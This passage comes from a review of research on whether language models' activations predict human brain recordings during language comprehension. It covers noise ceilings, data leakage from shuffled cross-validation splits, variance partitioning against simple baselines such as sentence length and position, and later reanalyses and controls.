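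Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain". They suggested that the brain's language system, like the models, might be optimised to predict upcoming words in order to extract meaning efficiently. They inferred from the untrained models that architecture contributes substantially to the match. More speculatively, they compared engineers' search for better architectures to evolution, which may have given the human cortex a structure that makes language easy to learn.

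The link between next-word prediction and brain scores is suggestive, and it appeared within each class of models, so it was not just a difference between old and new architectures. But a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in those scores, and models that predict text better may differ in other ways, such as size. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge that separating these factors would require training many models from scratch on different tasks, which they considered too expensive.

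The result for untrained models may have a simpler explanation. Random weights preserve much of the input, as in the untrained MLPs, so an untrained transformer could predict brain responses from simple properties of the text without processing language as the brain does. Feghhi and colleagues later identified such properties in these datasets.

### Noise ceilings within and between people

A *within-person ceiling* measures how consistently one person responds to the same stimulus. Suppose the variance of a voxel's response is 10, of which 4 units are shared with other people, 4 are reliable but specific to this person, and 2 are noise that changes with every repetition. Two recordings of this person's responses to the same sentences then have a correlation of $8/10 = 0.8$. A perfect model of this person would explain 80% of the variance in either recording, so its predictions would have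 a correlation of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ with that recording.

A *between-person ceiling* measures how well other people's recordings predict this person's. If the individual parts and the noise are independent between people, the average of $m$ others has a correlation with this person of

$$r_m = \frac{4}{\sqrt{10\,(4 + 6/m)}}.$$

This gives 0.40 with one other person, 0.54 with four, and approaches 0.63 as $m$ grows. Schrimpf and colleagues used regression to predict each participant's recordings from the others', then estimated the value for infinitely many people. This higher ceiling makes the test stricter, because scores are divided by it. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) also bases its ceiling on responses that people share.

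A model that captures only the shared part explains 4 of the 10 units, which gives a correlation of 0.63. It scores 100% against the ideal between-person ceiling, although it explains only half of the 8 reliable units. A model that captured only the individual part would also score 100%, because researchers fit the weights separately for each person. We therefore can't tell from the score which part of the response a model predicts, or whether anything reliable is left to explain.

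Removing the parts of the recordings that people don't share can also raise a model's score. *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment* analysed ECoG from eight people who listened to the same 30-minute podcast. When the researchers rebuilt each person's recording from signals common to the group, the average correlation of the encoding models rose from 0.188 to 0.257. They describe this as removing noise, but it can also remove reliable individual responses. In the example, the $R^2$ of the model that captures only the shared part would rise from 0.4 to 1.

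### Different encodings of the same computation

Lampinen and colleagues argue that some of the individual part may belong to the computation itself, because people may compute the same thing but represent it in incompatible ways. The individual part would be of little interest to a general theory of language if it came only from differences in anatomy, attention or personal associations.

The two exclusive-or (XOR) networks from earlier show how this could happen. A linear regression from one explains only a third of the variance in the other, because they share only XOR. If these networks were two people, the between-person ceiling would be an $R^2$ of one third. A linear regression from a third network that only copies $X$ and $Y$ explains two thirds of the variance in the network with units for "or" and "and", because it can predict the sum $X + Y$. The copying network would therefore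 score 200% of the ceiling without computing XOR.

In *A two-dimensional space of linguistic representations shared across individuals*, Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for common patterns in people's brain responses to varied sentences, without deciding in advance which features to look for. They found two dimensions that were robust across individuals. One appears to reflect how difficult a sentence is to process, and the other how abstract its meaning is. Together they accounted for about 34% of the explainable variance.

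If these two dimensions were all that people share, a model could reach the between-person ceiling and still miss about two thirds of the explainable variance. The gap may be smaller, because there may be weaker shared dimensions that the study could not detect reliably. The remaining responses could be different encodings of the same computation, but they could also reflect differences in what people think about while they read or listen.

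Reporting both ceilings would at least separate a model's failures from variation that no model could predict. This requires recording the same person several times with the same text. Pereira2018 has three recordings per sentence, but most studies with natural stories present each story only once.

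## Finding out what a brain score is made of

A language model can predict a brain recording because both reflect the meaning of the sentences, because both vary with sentence length, or because sentences read within the same minute produce similar brain responses for reasons unrelated to language. A brain score doesn't distinguish between these cases. To separate them, researchers build simple predictors that each contain only one kind of information, then measure how much the language model improves on their predictions.

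Feghhi and colleagues did this for the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used. They focused on GPT2-XL, the model with the best scores, and began with how the original study split the data into training and test sets.

### How shuffled splits leak information

In the larger Pereira2018 experiment, participants read 96 passages of four sentences each. A *shuffled split* assigns single sentences to folds at random, so the training data can include sentences from the same passage as a test sentence. With five folds, each of the other three sentences has about a 20% chance of landing in the test fold too. The chance that at least one of them is in the training data is therefore

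$$1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992.$$

A *contiguous split* keeps every passage together, which reduces this chance to zero.

The overlap matters because brain responses that are close in time resemble each other (*temporal autocorrelation*), partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose a voxel's response is the sum of an offset with a variance of 1, shared by all four sentences of a passage, and independent noise with a variance of 3. The offset might reflect how alert the participant was. If three sentences of a passage are in the training data, their average contains the offset plus noise with a variance of 1. The best prediction for the fourth sentence is half of that average, which gives an $R^2$ of $0.5/4 = 0.125$. A regression can achieve this with any predictors that identify which sentences share a passage. With a contiguous split, the training data contain no information about the offset,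 and the $R^2$ is zero.

Averaging the responses to the three repetitions doesn't solve the problem. If the offset changes from one repetition to the next, averaging reduces it in the same proportion as the noise.

GPT2-XL's activations indicate which sentences come from the same passage, because those sentences share a topic and the model processes each one with the earlier ones as context. The regression fits 1,600 weights, which is more than enough to learn what was unusual about the brain responses to each passage.

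### A control built from time alone

To find out how high a score one can get this way, Feghhi and colleagues built a control that contains no information about the words. They started with an identity matrix, in which every sentence has a 1 in its own column and 0 everywhere else, and smoothed it with a bell curve inside each passage. With the width they chose for Pereira2018, the block for a four-sentence passage looks roughly like this, apart from a scaling factor and the treatment of the edges:

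$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.90 & 0.66 & 0.39\\ 0.90 & 1 & 0.90 & 0.66\\ 0.66 & 0.90 & 1 & 0.90\\ 0.39 & 0.66 & 0.90 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the vector for one sentence, with zeros in the columns for all other passages, so sentences from different passages have perpendicular vectors. Neighbouring sentences within a passage have similar vectors. With contiguous splits, the control can't predict anything, because the columns for a test passage are zero throughout the training data.

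With shuffled splits, the control predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL did in both Pereira2018 experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the experiment with 384 sentences and 62.7% in the one with 243. Adding GPT2-XL to the control raised the control's score by only 15.3% and 37.7%, respectively.

Despite these percentages, the predicted responses may still have had something to do with language. Sentences in the same passage share a topic, so the control captures any response to that topic along with the unrelated fluctuations. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the two can't be separated in these data. But a predictor that uses no words can outscore GPT2-XL, so a high score on shuffled splits isn't evidence that a model resembles the brain.

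Shuffling also changed which layers scored best. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL's early and late layers had the highest scores and its middle layers the lowest. With contiguous splits, the order was almost reversed, and the correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in the larger experiment and −0.76 in the smaller one. A layer does well on shuffled splits if its vectors identify the passage, but to do well on contiguous splits, its vectors must encode properties that recur in other passages. Studies that used shuffled splits to choose the best layer, and then analysed only that layer, probably chose the wrong one.

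The inflation also occurs with long stories. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025), which introduces a software library for encoding models, tested it on fMRI recordings of 18 people listening to a 56-minute story and 49 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Scores were substantially lower with contiguous folds than with shuffled ones, and removing the scans next to the boundary between training and test data lowered them further. Removing these scans helps because the blood response is slow, so the response to words before the boundary continues after it.

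Even with contiguous splits, smooth signals can match each other by chance. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) therefore compares each language model's score with the highest score from several controls. One control uses random features with the same autocorrelation as the model's activations. Another uses the real activations shifted along the recording, so that they are just as smooth but no longer line up with the words.

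One argument for shuffled splits is that they give the regression training examples on every topic. In their follow-up study, Hadidi and colleagues kept most of this benefit without splitting any passage between the training and test sets. Pereira2018 has three or four passages on each of 24 topics per experiment, so they put at most one passage per topic in each test set and left the others for training.

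### Dividing up the explained variance

The percentages above come from *variance partitioning*, which compares three regressions. One uses only the simple predictors, one uses only the language model's activations, and one uses both. The share of the language model's score that the simple predictors account for is

$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{LM}}}\right)\times 100\%.$$

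The numerator is the variance that the language model explains and the simple predictors don't. If the language model adds nothing to the simple predictors, $\Omega$ is 100%. If the two explain entirely different variance, $R^2_{\text{both}} = R^2_{\text{simple}} + R^2_{\text{LM}}$, and $\Omega$ is 0%.

In the experiment with 384 sentences, GPT2-XL alone had an average $R^2$ of 0.0315. A set of simple predictors (sentence length, sentence position and word vectors) reached 0.0285, and the combination reached 0.0362. GPT2-XL therefore added 0.0077, which gives

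$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{0.0077}{0.0315} \approx 76\%.$$

By the same numbers, the total of 0.0362 consists of 0.0238 that both GPT2-XL and the simple predictors explain, 0.0077 that only GPT2-XL explains, and 0.0047 that only the simple predictors explain. This is why the simple predictors score 90% as high as GPT2-XL on their own but account for only 76% of its score.

Feghhi and colleagues report 81.2% for this comparison because they calculated the share for each participant and then averaged the shares. Suppose GPT2-XL explains 0.05 of the variance in one person and adds 0.015 to what the simple predictors explain, while in another person it explains 0.01 and adds 0.001. The shares are 70% and 90%, which average 80%. Averaging the $R^2$ values across people before calculating the share gives 73%, because the person whose responses GPT2-XL predicts better then counts for more. They also capped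 each participant's share at 100%, but that can only lower the mean.

Overfitting can distort the result in favour of the simple predictors. If the combined regression in the example had overfitted and reached only 0.0300, less than GPT2-XL alone, $\Omega$ would have risen to 95%. To prevent this, Feghhi and colleagues chose the best-scoring subset of the predictors for each voxel, and always kept GPT2-XL in the subset when calculating the combined score. The ratio also becomes unstable when the language model explains almost nothing, because the model's score is in the denominator.

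### Why random weights predict brain activity

Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that untrained models scored well because their architecture is brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that sentence length and position account for the scores. They represented each sentence by its length in words and four indicators of whether it came first, second, third or fourth in its passage. On contiguous splits, these five numbers alone predicted the recordings better than any combination that included the untrained GPT2-XL. They accounted for 98.4% of the untrained model's score in the larger experiment and 100% in the smaller one. After correction for the number of tests, adding the untrained model did not significantly improve the prediction in any voxel.

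GPT-2 encodes a sentence's position even with random weights because it adds a *position vector* to each token's vector. Each position in the text has its own vector, which is random before training but the same for every text. If sentences have about 12 tokens, the second sentence of every passage covers roughly tokens 13 to 24. The sum over its tokens then includes mostly the same position vectors in every passage, and a linear regression can detect their total.

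Sentence length becomes readable because of GELU, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward blocks. GELU turns an input of 1 into 0.84 but an input of −1 into only −0.16, so its average output is positive even when the inputs are spread evenly around zero. For inputs with a standard normal distribution, the average is about 0.28. The next matrix of random weights turns these positive averages into a constant vector, which the block adds at every token. Summing over the tokens makes this constant component grow with the length of the sentence, as in the earlier pooling example.

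The best layers fit this account. In the larger experiment, position was the more important predictor, and the best layer for six of ten random starts was the input layer, which contains the position vectors but comes before any GELU. In the smaller experiment, length mattered more, and the best layer always came after at least one block.

The explanation for length depends on summing over tokens, but Schrimpf and colleagues used the last token of each sentence. Their untrained models could still encode position, and also benefited from the leak in the shuffled splits. The scores don't support the idea that the transformer architecture makes a model process language as the brain does, because any system that tracks length and position would do as well on these data.

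### What the trained model's score contains

For the trained GPT2-XL, Feghhi and colleagues added predictors in order of complexity. After length and position, they added *static word vectors*, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. They replaced pronouns with the words they referred to, then summed the vectors of each sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Next they added separate vectors for different senses of a word, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the computer device. The last set of predictors represented sentence structure. They replaced each sentence's content words with others of the same grammatical type, ran 100 such sentences through GPT2-XL and averaged the activations, so that mainly the structure remained.

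| Predictors, added one set at a time | Share of GPT2-XL's score, 384 sentences | Share, 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The static vectors in the table were averages of activations from another transformer, RoBERTa-Large, so they may have reflected how it processes context. Feghhi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with GloVe, an older method that doesn't use a transformer, and left the pronouns as they were. Length, position and the GloVe vectors accounted for 85.4% and 90.1% of GPT2-XL's score. So predictors that ignore word order within a sentence, and how words affect each other's meaning, were enough to reproduce most of the score. The results were similar for RoBERTa-Large's score.

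GPT2-XL and the brain may still share more than these simple features. The regression must estimate 1,600 weights for GPT2-XL from about 340 noisy responses, but only five for length and position. The ridge penalty also shrinks the weights of weakly represented features most, as in the earlier example. A contextual feature that accounts for little of GPT2-XL's variance could therefore be important in both systems yet add almost nothing to the score. Feghhi and colleagues expect that the gap between simple and complex predictors may be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

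### Electrodes and stories

Shuffled splits distorted the results less for Fedorenko2016, the ECoG dataset with eight-word sentences. The time-only control accounted for 56.8% of GPT2-XL's score, and layers ranked similarly under both kinds of split ($r = 0.62$). ECoG signals probably have less autocorrelation than fMRI signals.

With contiguous splits, a predictor containing only a word's position in its sentence did 90.8% as well as GPT2-XL and accounted for 81.6% of GPT2-XL's score. Position also explained the untrained model's score, and adding that model to the position predictor did not significantly improve the prediction for any electrode after correction for multiple tests.

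Word position may be more than a nuisance variable here. The researchers who collected the data had found that activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and they attributed this to the sentence's meaning gradually building up. Suppose an electrode responds only to how much meaning a person has built up so far, and this has a correlation of 0.9 with word position. Position would still explain $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the variance in the response. Variance partitioning can show that two sets of predictors overlap, but not which of them the brain responds to. Separating position from meaning would require sentences in which meaning builds up at different rates.

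Shuffling had the most extreme effect on Blank2014, the dataset with spoken stories. The time-only control had an $R^2$ more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL. Scans in this dataset are only two seconds apart, compared with eight seconds between sentences in Pereira2018. Preprocessing also removed fluctuations faster than about 11 seconds, which makes neighbouring scans even more alike. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL predicted none of the 60 regions significantly better than the average response did, after correction for multiple tests.

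### The larger reanalysis

Hadidi and colleagues published an expanded version of this work in *Nature Communications* in April 2026, with 45 language models and three ways of pooling tokens. The time-only control again matched or beat GPT2-XL on shuffled splits in all three datasets with every pooling method. In Pereira2018, the layer rankings from shuffled splits correlated negatively with those from contiguous splits under all three methods, from −0.60 to −0.86.

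Last-token pooling, the most common choice for Pereira2018, gave the lowest scores on that dataset and favoured unidirectional models. Binhuraib and colleagues also found that using only the last token in each scan consistently lowered GPT-2's scores on three story datasets. When Hadidi and colleagues used contiguous splits and the best pooling method for each model, unidirectional transformers no longer consistently scored higher than bidirectional ones or recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. Models that predicted the next word better did not have significantly higher brain scores either, unless the comparison included the two static word-vector models.

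Their main baseline combined position with *word rate*, the number of words in each sentence or scan. For Blank2014, the position signal rises at the start of a story and then stays constant. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth had already noticed a positional signal in the first 100 seconds of other stories and excluded that part from their tests. In Blank2014, the baseline predicted the recordings better than the language models did. The baseline did about as well as the language models in Fedorenko2016 and about as well as static word vectors in Pereira2018.

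For Pereira2018, Hadidi and colleagues also added GloVe vectors to this baseline. The simple predictors accounted for over 85% of GPT2-XL's score on Pereira2018, over 80% on Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% on Blank2014. Adding GPT2-XL to them significantly improved the prediction in about 3.4% of the voxels in Pereira2018, 4.7% of the electrodes in Fedorenko2016 and none of the brain regions in Blank2014. RoBERTa-Large, a Llama model and the recurrent model RWKV gave similar results. For an untrained GPT2-XL, position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% of the score in every dataset.

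GPT2-XL still had a small advantage. With two of the three pooling methods, it predicted Pereira2018 significantly better across participants than the combined simple predictors did. The source of that advantage is unclear, because even the more interesting features are correlated with simple ones in this dataset. Position and word rate accounted for about 55% of the score of the GloVe vectors and over 80% of the score of the sentence-structure predictor. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that Pereira2018 is poorly suited to deciding whether a model's score comes from word meaning or syntax.

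### Removing position and adding training

Another way to test the role of position is to remove it from the model. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, set the position vectors to zero in eight unidirectional and eight bidirectional models, using the 243 sentences of the smaller Pereira2018 experiment. Brain scores fell by up to 0.4, on a scale where the noise ceiling is 1. They fell more for unidirectional models than for bidirectional ones, some of which seemed to recover part of the word order from context.

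Parra treats this manipulation as a way of weakening the models' information about syntax. There are at least two other possible explanations for the drop. The study averaged the tokens of each sentence in the unidirectional models, and the average position vector of a 12-token sentence differs from that of an 18-token sentence, so removing the position vectors could also remove information about sentence length. The models were also never trained without position vectors, so zeroing these vectors may have degraded everything the models compute. Adding length and position to the regression in both conditions would show how much of the drop these two features explain. Parra also doesn't specify whether the five folds kept passages together, so leakage may have affected the scores.

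The same study found that three models trained on protein sequences scored at most 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the weakest text model. In this setup, a transformer architecture alone was therefore not enough to match the text models' scores, although a model with a protein vocabulary is an easy baseline to beat on English text.

A fairer baseline is the same network with the same vocabulary and random weights. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small GPT-2 models from scratch, five on simple English stories and the other 20 on four forms of computer code. Three further models kept their random weights. These are the average correlations with the brain recordings over all layers:

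| Dataset | Random weights | Code | English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Tuckute2024 contains the average response of five people's language areas to 1,000 sentences. Parra split these sentences at random, but kept each passage, story or sentence together when splitting the other datasets. The random models reached 84% of the English-trained models' score on Tuckute2024 and 52% on Pereira2018. Training on code added little or nothing.

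The advantage of training on English over training on code was statistically clear for Pereira2018 and Tuckute2024. The advantage over random weights was about as large, but with only three random models it did not remain significant after correction for the number of tests. On Fedorenko2016, training on English brought no improvement, which fits the finding that word position explains most of the score there. Parra recommends reporting brain scores as increments over a matched random model. This subtracts the contribution of whatever random weights already encode, such as length and position, but the increment may still come from the meanings of single words rather than from context.

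### What the open review changed

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works mainly with brain recordings of people listening to long stories, reviewed the preprint by Hadidi and colleagues (*Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*, 2025). He agrees with its criticism of shuffled splits, but his main worry was that readers would take this criticism as a case against encoding models in general.

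Nastase checked several studies and found that most had avoided the error. Caucheteux and King had used contiguous splits, Huth's group usually tests on a story not used in training, and Toneva's group had split the data by scanner run. He admits that his selection was biased towards work he knew. Many fMRI studies had also controlled for word rate and similar features since at least 2016.

Nastase's other general objection was that the datasets have only five to ten participants and that two of the three use short texts, which may not reveal any advantage a language model has. A result that disappears in these datasets may still hold in larger ones. He also suspected that the narrow selection of brain areas, discussed in the previous section, might have left regions that are unusually easy to predict from time, position and word rate. He asked whether the preprocessing had removed slow drifts,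 since these would help the time-only control. He also listed stricter tests than a contiguous split, such as predicting responses to words absent from the training data or predicting one person's responses with a regression fitted to another's.

Hadidi and colleagues addressed many of these points in the published paper. In the preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), they had blamed "fragile" methods for many unreliable findings. In the final title they claim only that spurious alignment *can* emerge from non-robust methods, and in the text they limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They also surveyed 28 studies that used other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one. Of the eight studies they identified with shuffled splits, only one had clearly stated how it divided the data, so readers of the other seven could not have noticed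 the problem.

They also changed the standardisation and the treatment of negative $R^2$ values, as the previous section described. They repeated their significance tests with errors averaged over whole passages, because errors on neighbouring sentences are not independent. The main results stayed the same.

Hadidi and colleagues report that the preprocessing of Pereira2018 had removed drifts slower than 200 seconds. A passage takes only about 36 seconds, so this filter leaves plenty of variation from one passage to the next for the time-only control to fit. They did not test other preprocessing choices.

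They also did not extend the analysis to larger datasets or voxels outside the language areas. They list both as limitations, and acknowledge that position and word rate may have a particular advantage in the regions they studied.

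## Which model-to-brain findings hold up, and what they permit one to claim

Hadidi and colleagues limited their conclusions to three small datasets, so other recordings are needed to judge how well language models predict brain activity. Several studies with more participants or longer texts kept their training and test data apart and still found that predictions generalised. This supports the weakest claim, that language models can predict brain activity in new data. Stronger claims are that they predict it better than simpler alternatives, that a particular kind of information is responsible, or that the brain and the model perform similar computations.

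### Predicting responses to new language

Caucheteux and King analysed responses to 400 isolated sentences, using contiguous splits. As Nastase points out in *Open reviews*, they found the same link between next-word prediction and brain scores as Schrimpf and colleagues, but in 100 people with fMRI and 95 with MEG. With so many participants, a few unusual brains are unlikely to explain the link. But because the sentences were isolated, the study can't show whether a model's memory for a long story improves its brain score.

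Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Computational Principles for Language Processing in Humans and Deep Language Models*, used ECoG from nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. A 2024 follow-up with three patients tested predictions on words that were absent from the regression's training data. This prevents the regression from learning the typical response to "dog" and reusing it when "dog" comes up again. The language model's vectors still predicted the responses better than static word vectors did. However, broad features can also pass this test. If nouns and verbs produce different responses, a regression can apply that difference to new nouns.

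Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Language Encoding Models in fMRI*, recorded three people's brain responses for many hours and tested predictions of those responses on held-out stories. They compared models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Prediction improved with the logarithm of model size, by about 15% from the smallest model to the largest. That range covers almost eight doublings, so each doubling improved prediction by about 2%.

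The alignment scores are still low in absolute terms. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) fitted encoding models to seven people's fMRI responses to nine stories from *The Moth Radio Hour* and tested them on a tenth. The squared correlation for LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.039 over the whole brain, even though they included only voxels with an estimated noise ceiling above 0.4.

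### Whether larger models still predict better

A larger model usually has longer activation vectors, which give the regression more predictors. Its score can therefore be higher than a smaller model's even if its activations are no more brain-like. Researchers have tried two corrections, and both remove the advantage of size.

The first is to use the same number of units from every model. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) studied eight Pythia models, which share their training text and range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. From each model they took the 128 units that best distinguished sentences from lists of nonwords, the same kind of test used to locate language areas in the brain. They then used regression to predict five sets of brain recordings from these units, testing on stories or topics left out of the fitting. With the number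 of units fixed, a model's size no longer reliably predicted its brain score.

This correction may be too strict for large models. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 4,096 units, so 128 units are about one in a thousand of its units. If larger models spread the relevant information over more units, selecting a fixed number of them captures less of it. AlKhamissi and colleagues found similar results with other numbers of units, but any fixed number leaves out a larger share of a larger model.

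The second correction is to compare each trained model with an untrained copy, whose vectors are just as long. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, first tested 25 trained models from five families, including Qwen-3 and Gemma-3. Larger models predicted the responses better in three of five datasets, including the fMRI dataset Pereira2018. In the other fMRI dataset, of 78 people listening to stories, size made no significant difference.

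Lin and colleagues compared trained and untrained Pythia models at four depths. The untrained models' predictions also improved with size in most datasets. As the models grew, the difference between trained and untrained models shrank significantly in 14 of 20 tests, and in both fMRI datasets it reached zero at a few billion parameters. They suggest that language models may process sentences quite differently from people, and that the mismatch grows with size.

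The subtraction doesn't establish this, because it compares how much variance two models explain, not whether they explain the same variance. Suppose an untrained model explains 9% of the variance through sentence position, and its trained copy explains a different 9% through word meaning. Both have a correlation of 0.30, so the difference is zero. But a regression with both would explain 18%, half of it due to training. For Pereira2018, Lin and colleagues also used Schrimpf and colleagues' five-fold procedure, which allows leakage that may raise the scores of longer vectors more.

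Other evidence suggests that size matters less than it once seemed to. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used brain recordings from 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. It compared six models from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, and found no systematic gain from size. But the largest models were only about twice the size of the smallest, and a gain of 2% per doubling would be hard to detect over that range.

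Language skill and brain scores also stop improving together during training. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested each Pythia model at 34 points in its training on about 300 billion tokens. Brain scores peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens and then levelled off or declined, while the models continued to improve at other tasks. The correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores faded once the models predicted words better than people do.

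A model's score could fall even if the model still computes everything it has in common with the brain. In the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied, learning additional features reduced the share of variance that other features explained. A large model might likewise compute everything a small one does but represent the relevant features more weakly relative to the rest. Ridge regression would then make less use of them. Nobody has tested whether this explains the decline.

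### Advantages over matched controls

An untrained copy is only one possible control. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, a June 2026 preprint by Xiao Jia, compared eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with the smooth random features and time-shifted activations described earlier, and with other controls, such as activations for shuffled words. The datasets were Brain Treebank (recordings from inside the skulls of ten people watching films), Podcast ECoG (nine people) and MEG-MASC (MEG from eleven people listening to stories).

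Each comparison combined one dataset, model and layer with one of six language-related quantities, such as a change in meaning from one word to the next. To pass, the model had to beat both a baseline of simple features and the strongest control. Of 432 comparisons, 67 passed:

| Dataset | Comparisons passed | Average correlation per participant | Average lead over the strongest control |
|---|---|---|---|
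| Brain Treebank | 38 of 144 | 0.0058 | −0.0673 |
| Podcast ECoG | 29 of 144 | 0.0033 | −0.0440 |
| MEG-MASC | 0 of 144 | −0.0001 | −0.0627 |

The models therefore beat the controls in some configurations, but not on average. Of the 67 successes, 18 came from the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined a word with its context, so those 18 can't be evidence that the brain and the model process context alike. Model size made little difference. The largest model had ten successes, and DistilGPT-2, one of the smallest, had nine.

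The preprint also describes positive predictions as widespread, because 5,541 of 11,232 more detailed scores (49%) were above zero. One would expect about the same share if the models predicted nothing and their scores scattered evenly around zero.

Choosing the strongest control makes the test strict. If a model and nine controls were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best control would beat the model by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. But that strictness doesn't fully explain the negative results. When Jia compared the models with five types of control one at a time, the models' average lead was at or below zero against four of them and only 0.0023 against the fifth.

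A bigger problem is that Jia's average correlations are close to zero. The study described earlier that aligned podcast listeners' ECoG recordings had an average correlation of 0.188 before alignment. The two studies used different electrodes, models and time windows, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, Jia's analysis may have lost much of the predictable signal before comparing the models, in which case its results are weak evidence of how brain-like the models are.

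A month earlier, the same author had reported a different result from the same three datasets. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposed four tests of increasing strength. The model must:

- predict responses better than the controls;
- reproduce the pattern of differences between recording sites;
- predict worse when the analyst removes a particular kind of information;
- come reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings.

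A comparison counts as evidence of alignment only if it passes all four tests and the result recurs across recordings. None of the 414 comparisons in the May preprint passed even the first test. Of these, 378 came from MEG-MASC, where nothing passed in June either. But the other 36 came from two datasets with a 23% success rate in June, so about eight of them should have passed. The counts evidently depend on details of the analysis, so neither June's 67 nor May's zero is a reliable estimate of how often language models beat good controls.

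The graded tests are more useful than the counts if real brains can pass them. Jia checked this by using one brain recording in place of the model. In Brain Treebank, recordings from different sessions passed all nine versions of the second test. In Podcast ECoG, one person's recording passed none when used to predict another person's pattern, so a language model's failure on that dataset is uninformative.

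### Word meaning and sentence structure

Even a clear advantage over controls doesn't show which kind of information is responsible. Researchers can test this by changing the text that the model receives while keeping the brain recordings the same. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure* (Kauf et al., 2024) used the Pereira2018 recordings, made while people read intact sentences, but gave GPT2-XL altered versions, for example with words reordered or removed. Brain scores depended mostly on the content words, and much less on word order or function words such as "the" and "of".

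The finding agrees with the analyses by Feghhi and colleagues, in which static word vectors, sentence length and position reproduced most of GPT2-XL's score. These results concern what the score depends on and don't show that the brain responds little to syntax, because the model may represent syntax more weakly than word meaning.

The earlier example shows how large this effect can be. In the layer $h = 3s\,u + t\,v$, let $s$ now stand for a word's meaning and $t$ for sentence structure. A voxel responds equally to both ($y = s + t$), and with a penalty of $\alpha = 9$, ridge regression predicts

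$$\hat y = 0.5s + 0.1t.$$

This gives an $R^2$ of 0.47. If scrambling the sentence removes the structural signal, $R^2$ falls by 0.095, whereas removing the word's meaning lowers it by 0.375. Word meaning appears to matter about four times as much as structure, although the voxel responds equally to both. A fairer test would first find the directions that carry syntax and give them their own penalty, as in banded ridge regression.

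Kolling and Toneva examined the contribution of meaning in more detail by describing each content word with 65 ratings, such as how strongly its meaning involves colour, motion or other people. Four language models rated the words in context. Their ratings reached 75 to 81% of the noise ceiling when compared with judgements from 921 people.

The researchers predicted the fMRI responses from LLaMA2-7B's activations ($L$), from the ratings ($S$), and from both together. The shared part is

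$$C = r_L^2 + r_S^2 - r_{L+S}^2 = 0.039 + 0.028 - 0.039 = 0.028.$$

The ratings therefore account for about 71% of what LLaMA2-7B explains, and LLaMA2-7B also predicts almost everything the ratings do. The remaining 29% may partly come from longer context, since the model processed at least 256 preceding words and the ratings used only ten.

Shared variance isn't necessarily semantic, though. Kolling and Toneva summed the ratings of all the words in each scan, so the totals partly reflect how many words a person heard. They note that this affects the correlations between ratings, but they don't include word rate as a separate group of predictors in their partition, so some of the 71% could come from word rate. Adding it as a third group would show how much.

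Removing the most important property of meaning reduced the shared variance by only about 3%. Removing the top twenty together reduced it by 27%, more than the 17% sum of their separate effects. The ratings overlap, so when one property is removed, the others can partly replace it, much as a network with two copies of a feature can still work after losing one. Judging each property by the effect of removing it alone would therefore underestimate the importance of most of them.

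AlKhamissi and colleagues infer that the brain's language network mainly encodes formal linguistic structure, a conclusion that seems to conflict with the scrambling results. They distinguished formal competence, meaning knowledge of linguistic rules, from functional competence, such as commonsense reasoning and knowledge of the world. During training, brain scores rose and then levelled off after roughly 4 billion tokens, at about the same time as scores on two grammar benchmarks, while functional competence continued to improve.

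Grammar scores and brain scores can rise together during training without depending on the same information. If a model learns common word meanings and basic grammar early, both scores will rise at that stage even if only word meaning predicts brain activity. The timing is good evidence that brain scores don't require the reasoning skills models acquire later, but much weaker evidence that they reflect grammar.

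### Next-word prediction or generally useful features

Schrimpf and colleagues interpreted the link between next-word prediction and brain scores as evidence for *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input. Goldstein and colleagues offered more direct evidence. In their ECoG recordings, a word's vector predicted some of the neural activity recorded before the word began. They also reported that the brain and the language model both compare their predictions with the word that arrives, and respond more strongly when it is unexpected.

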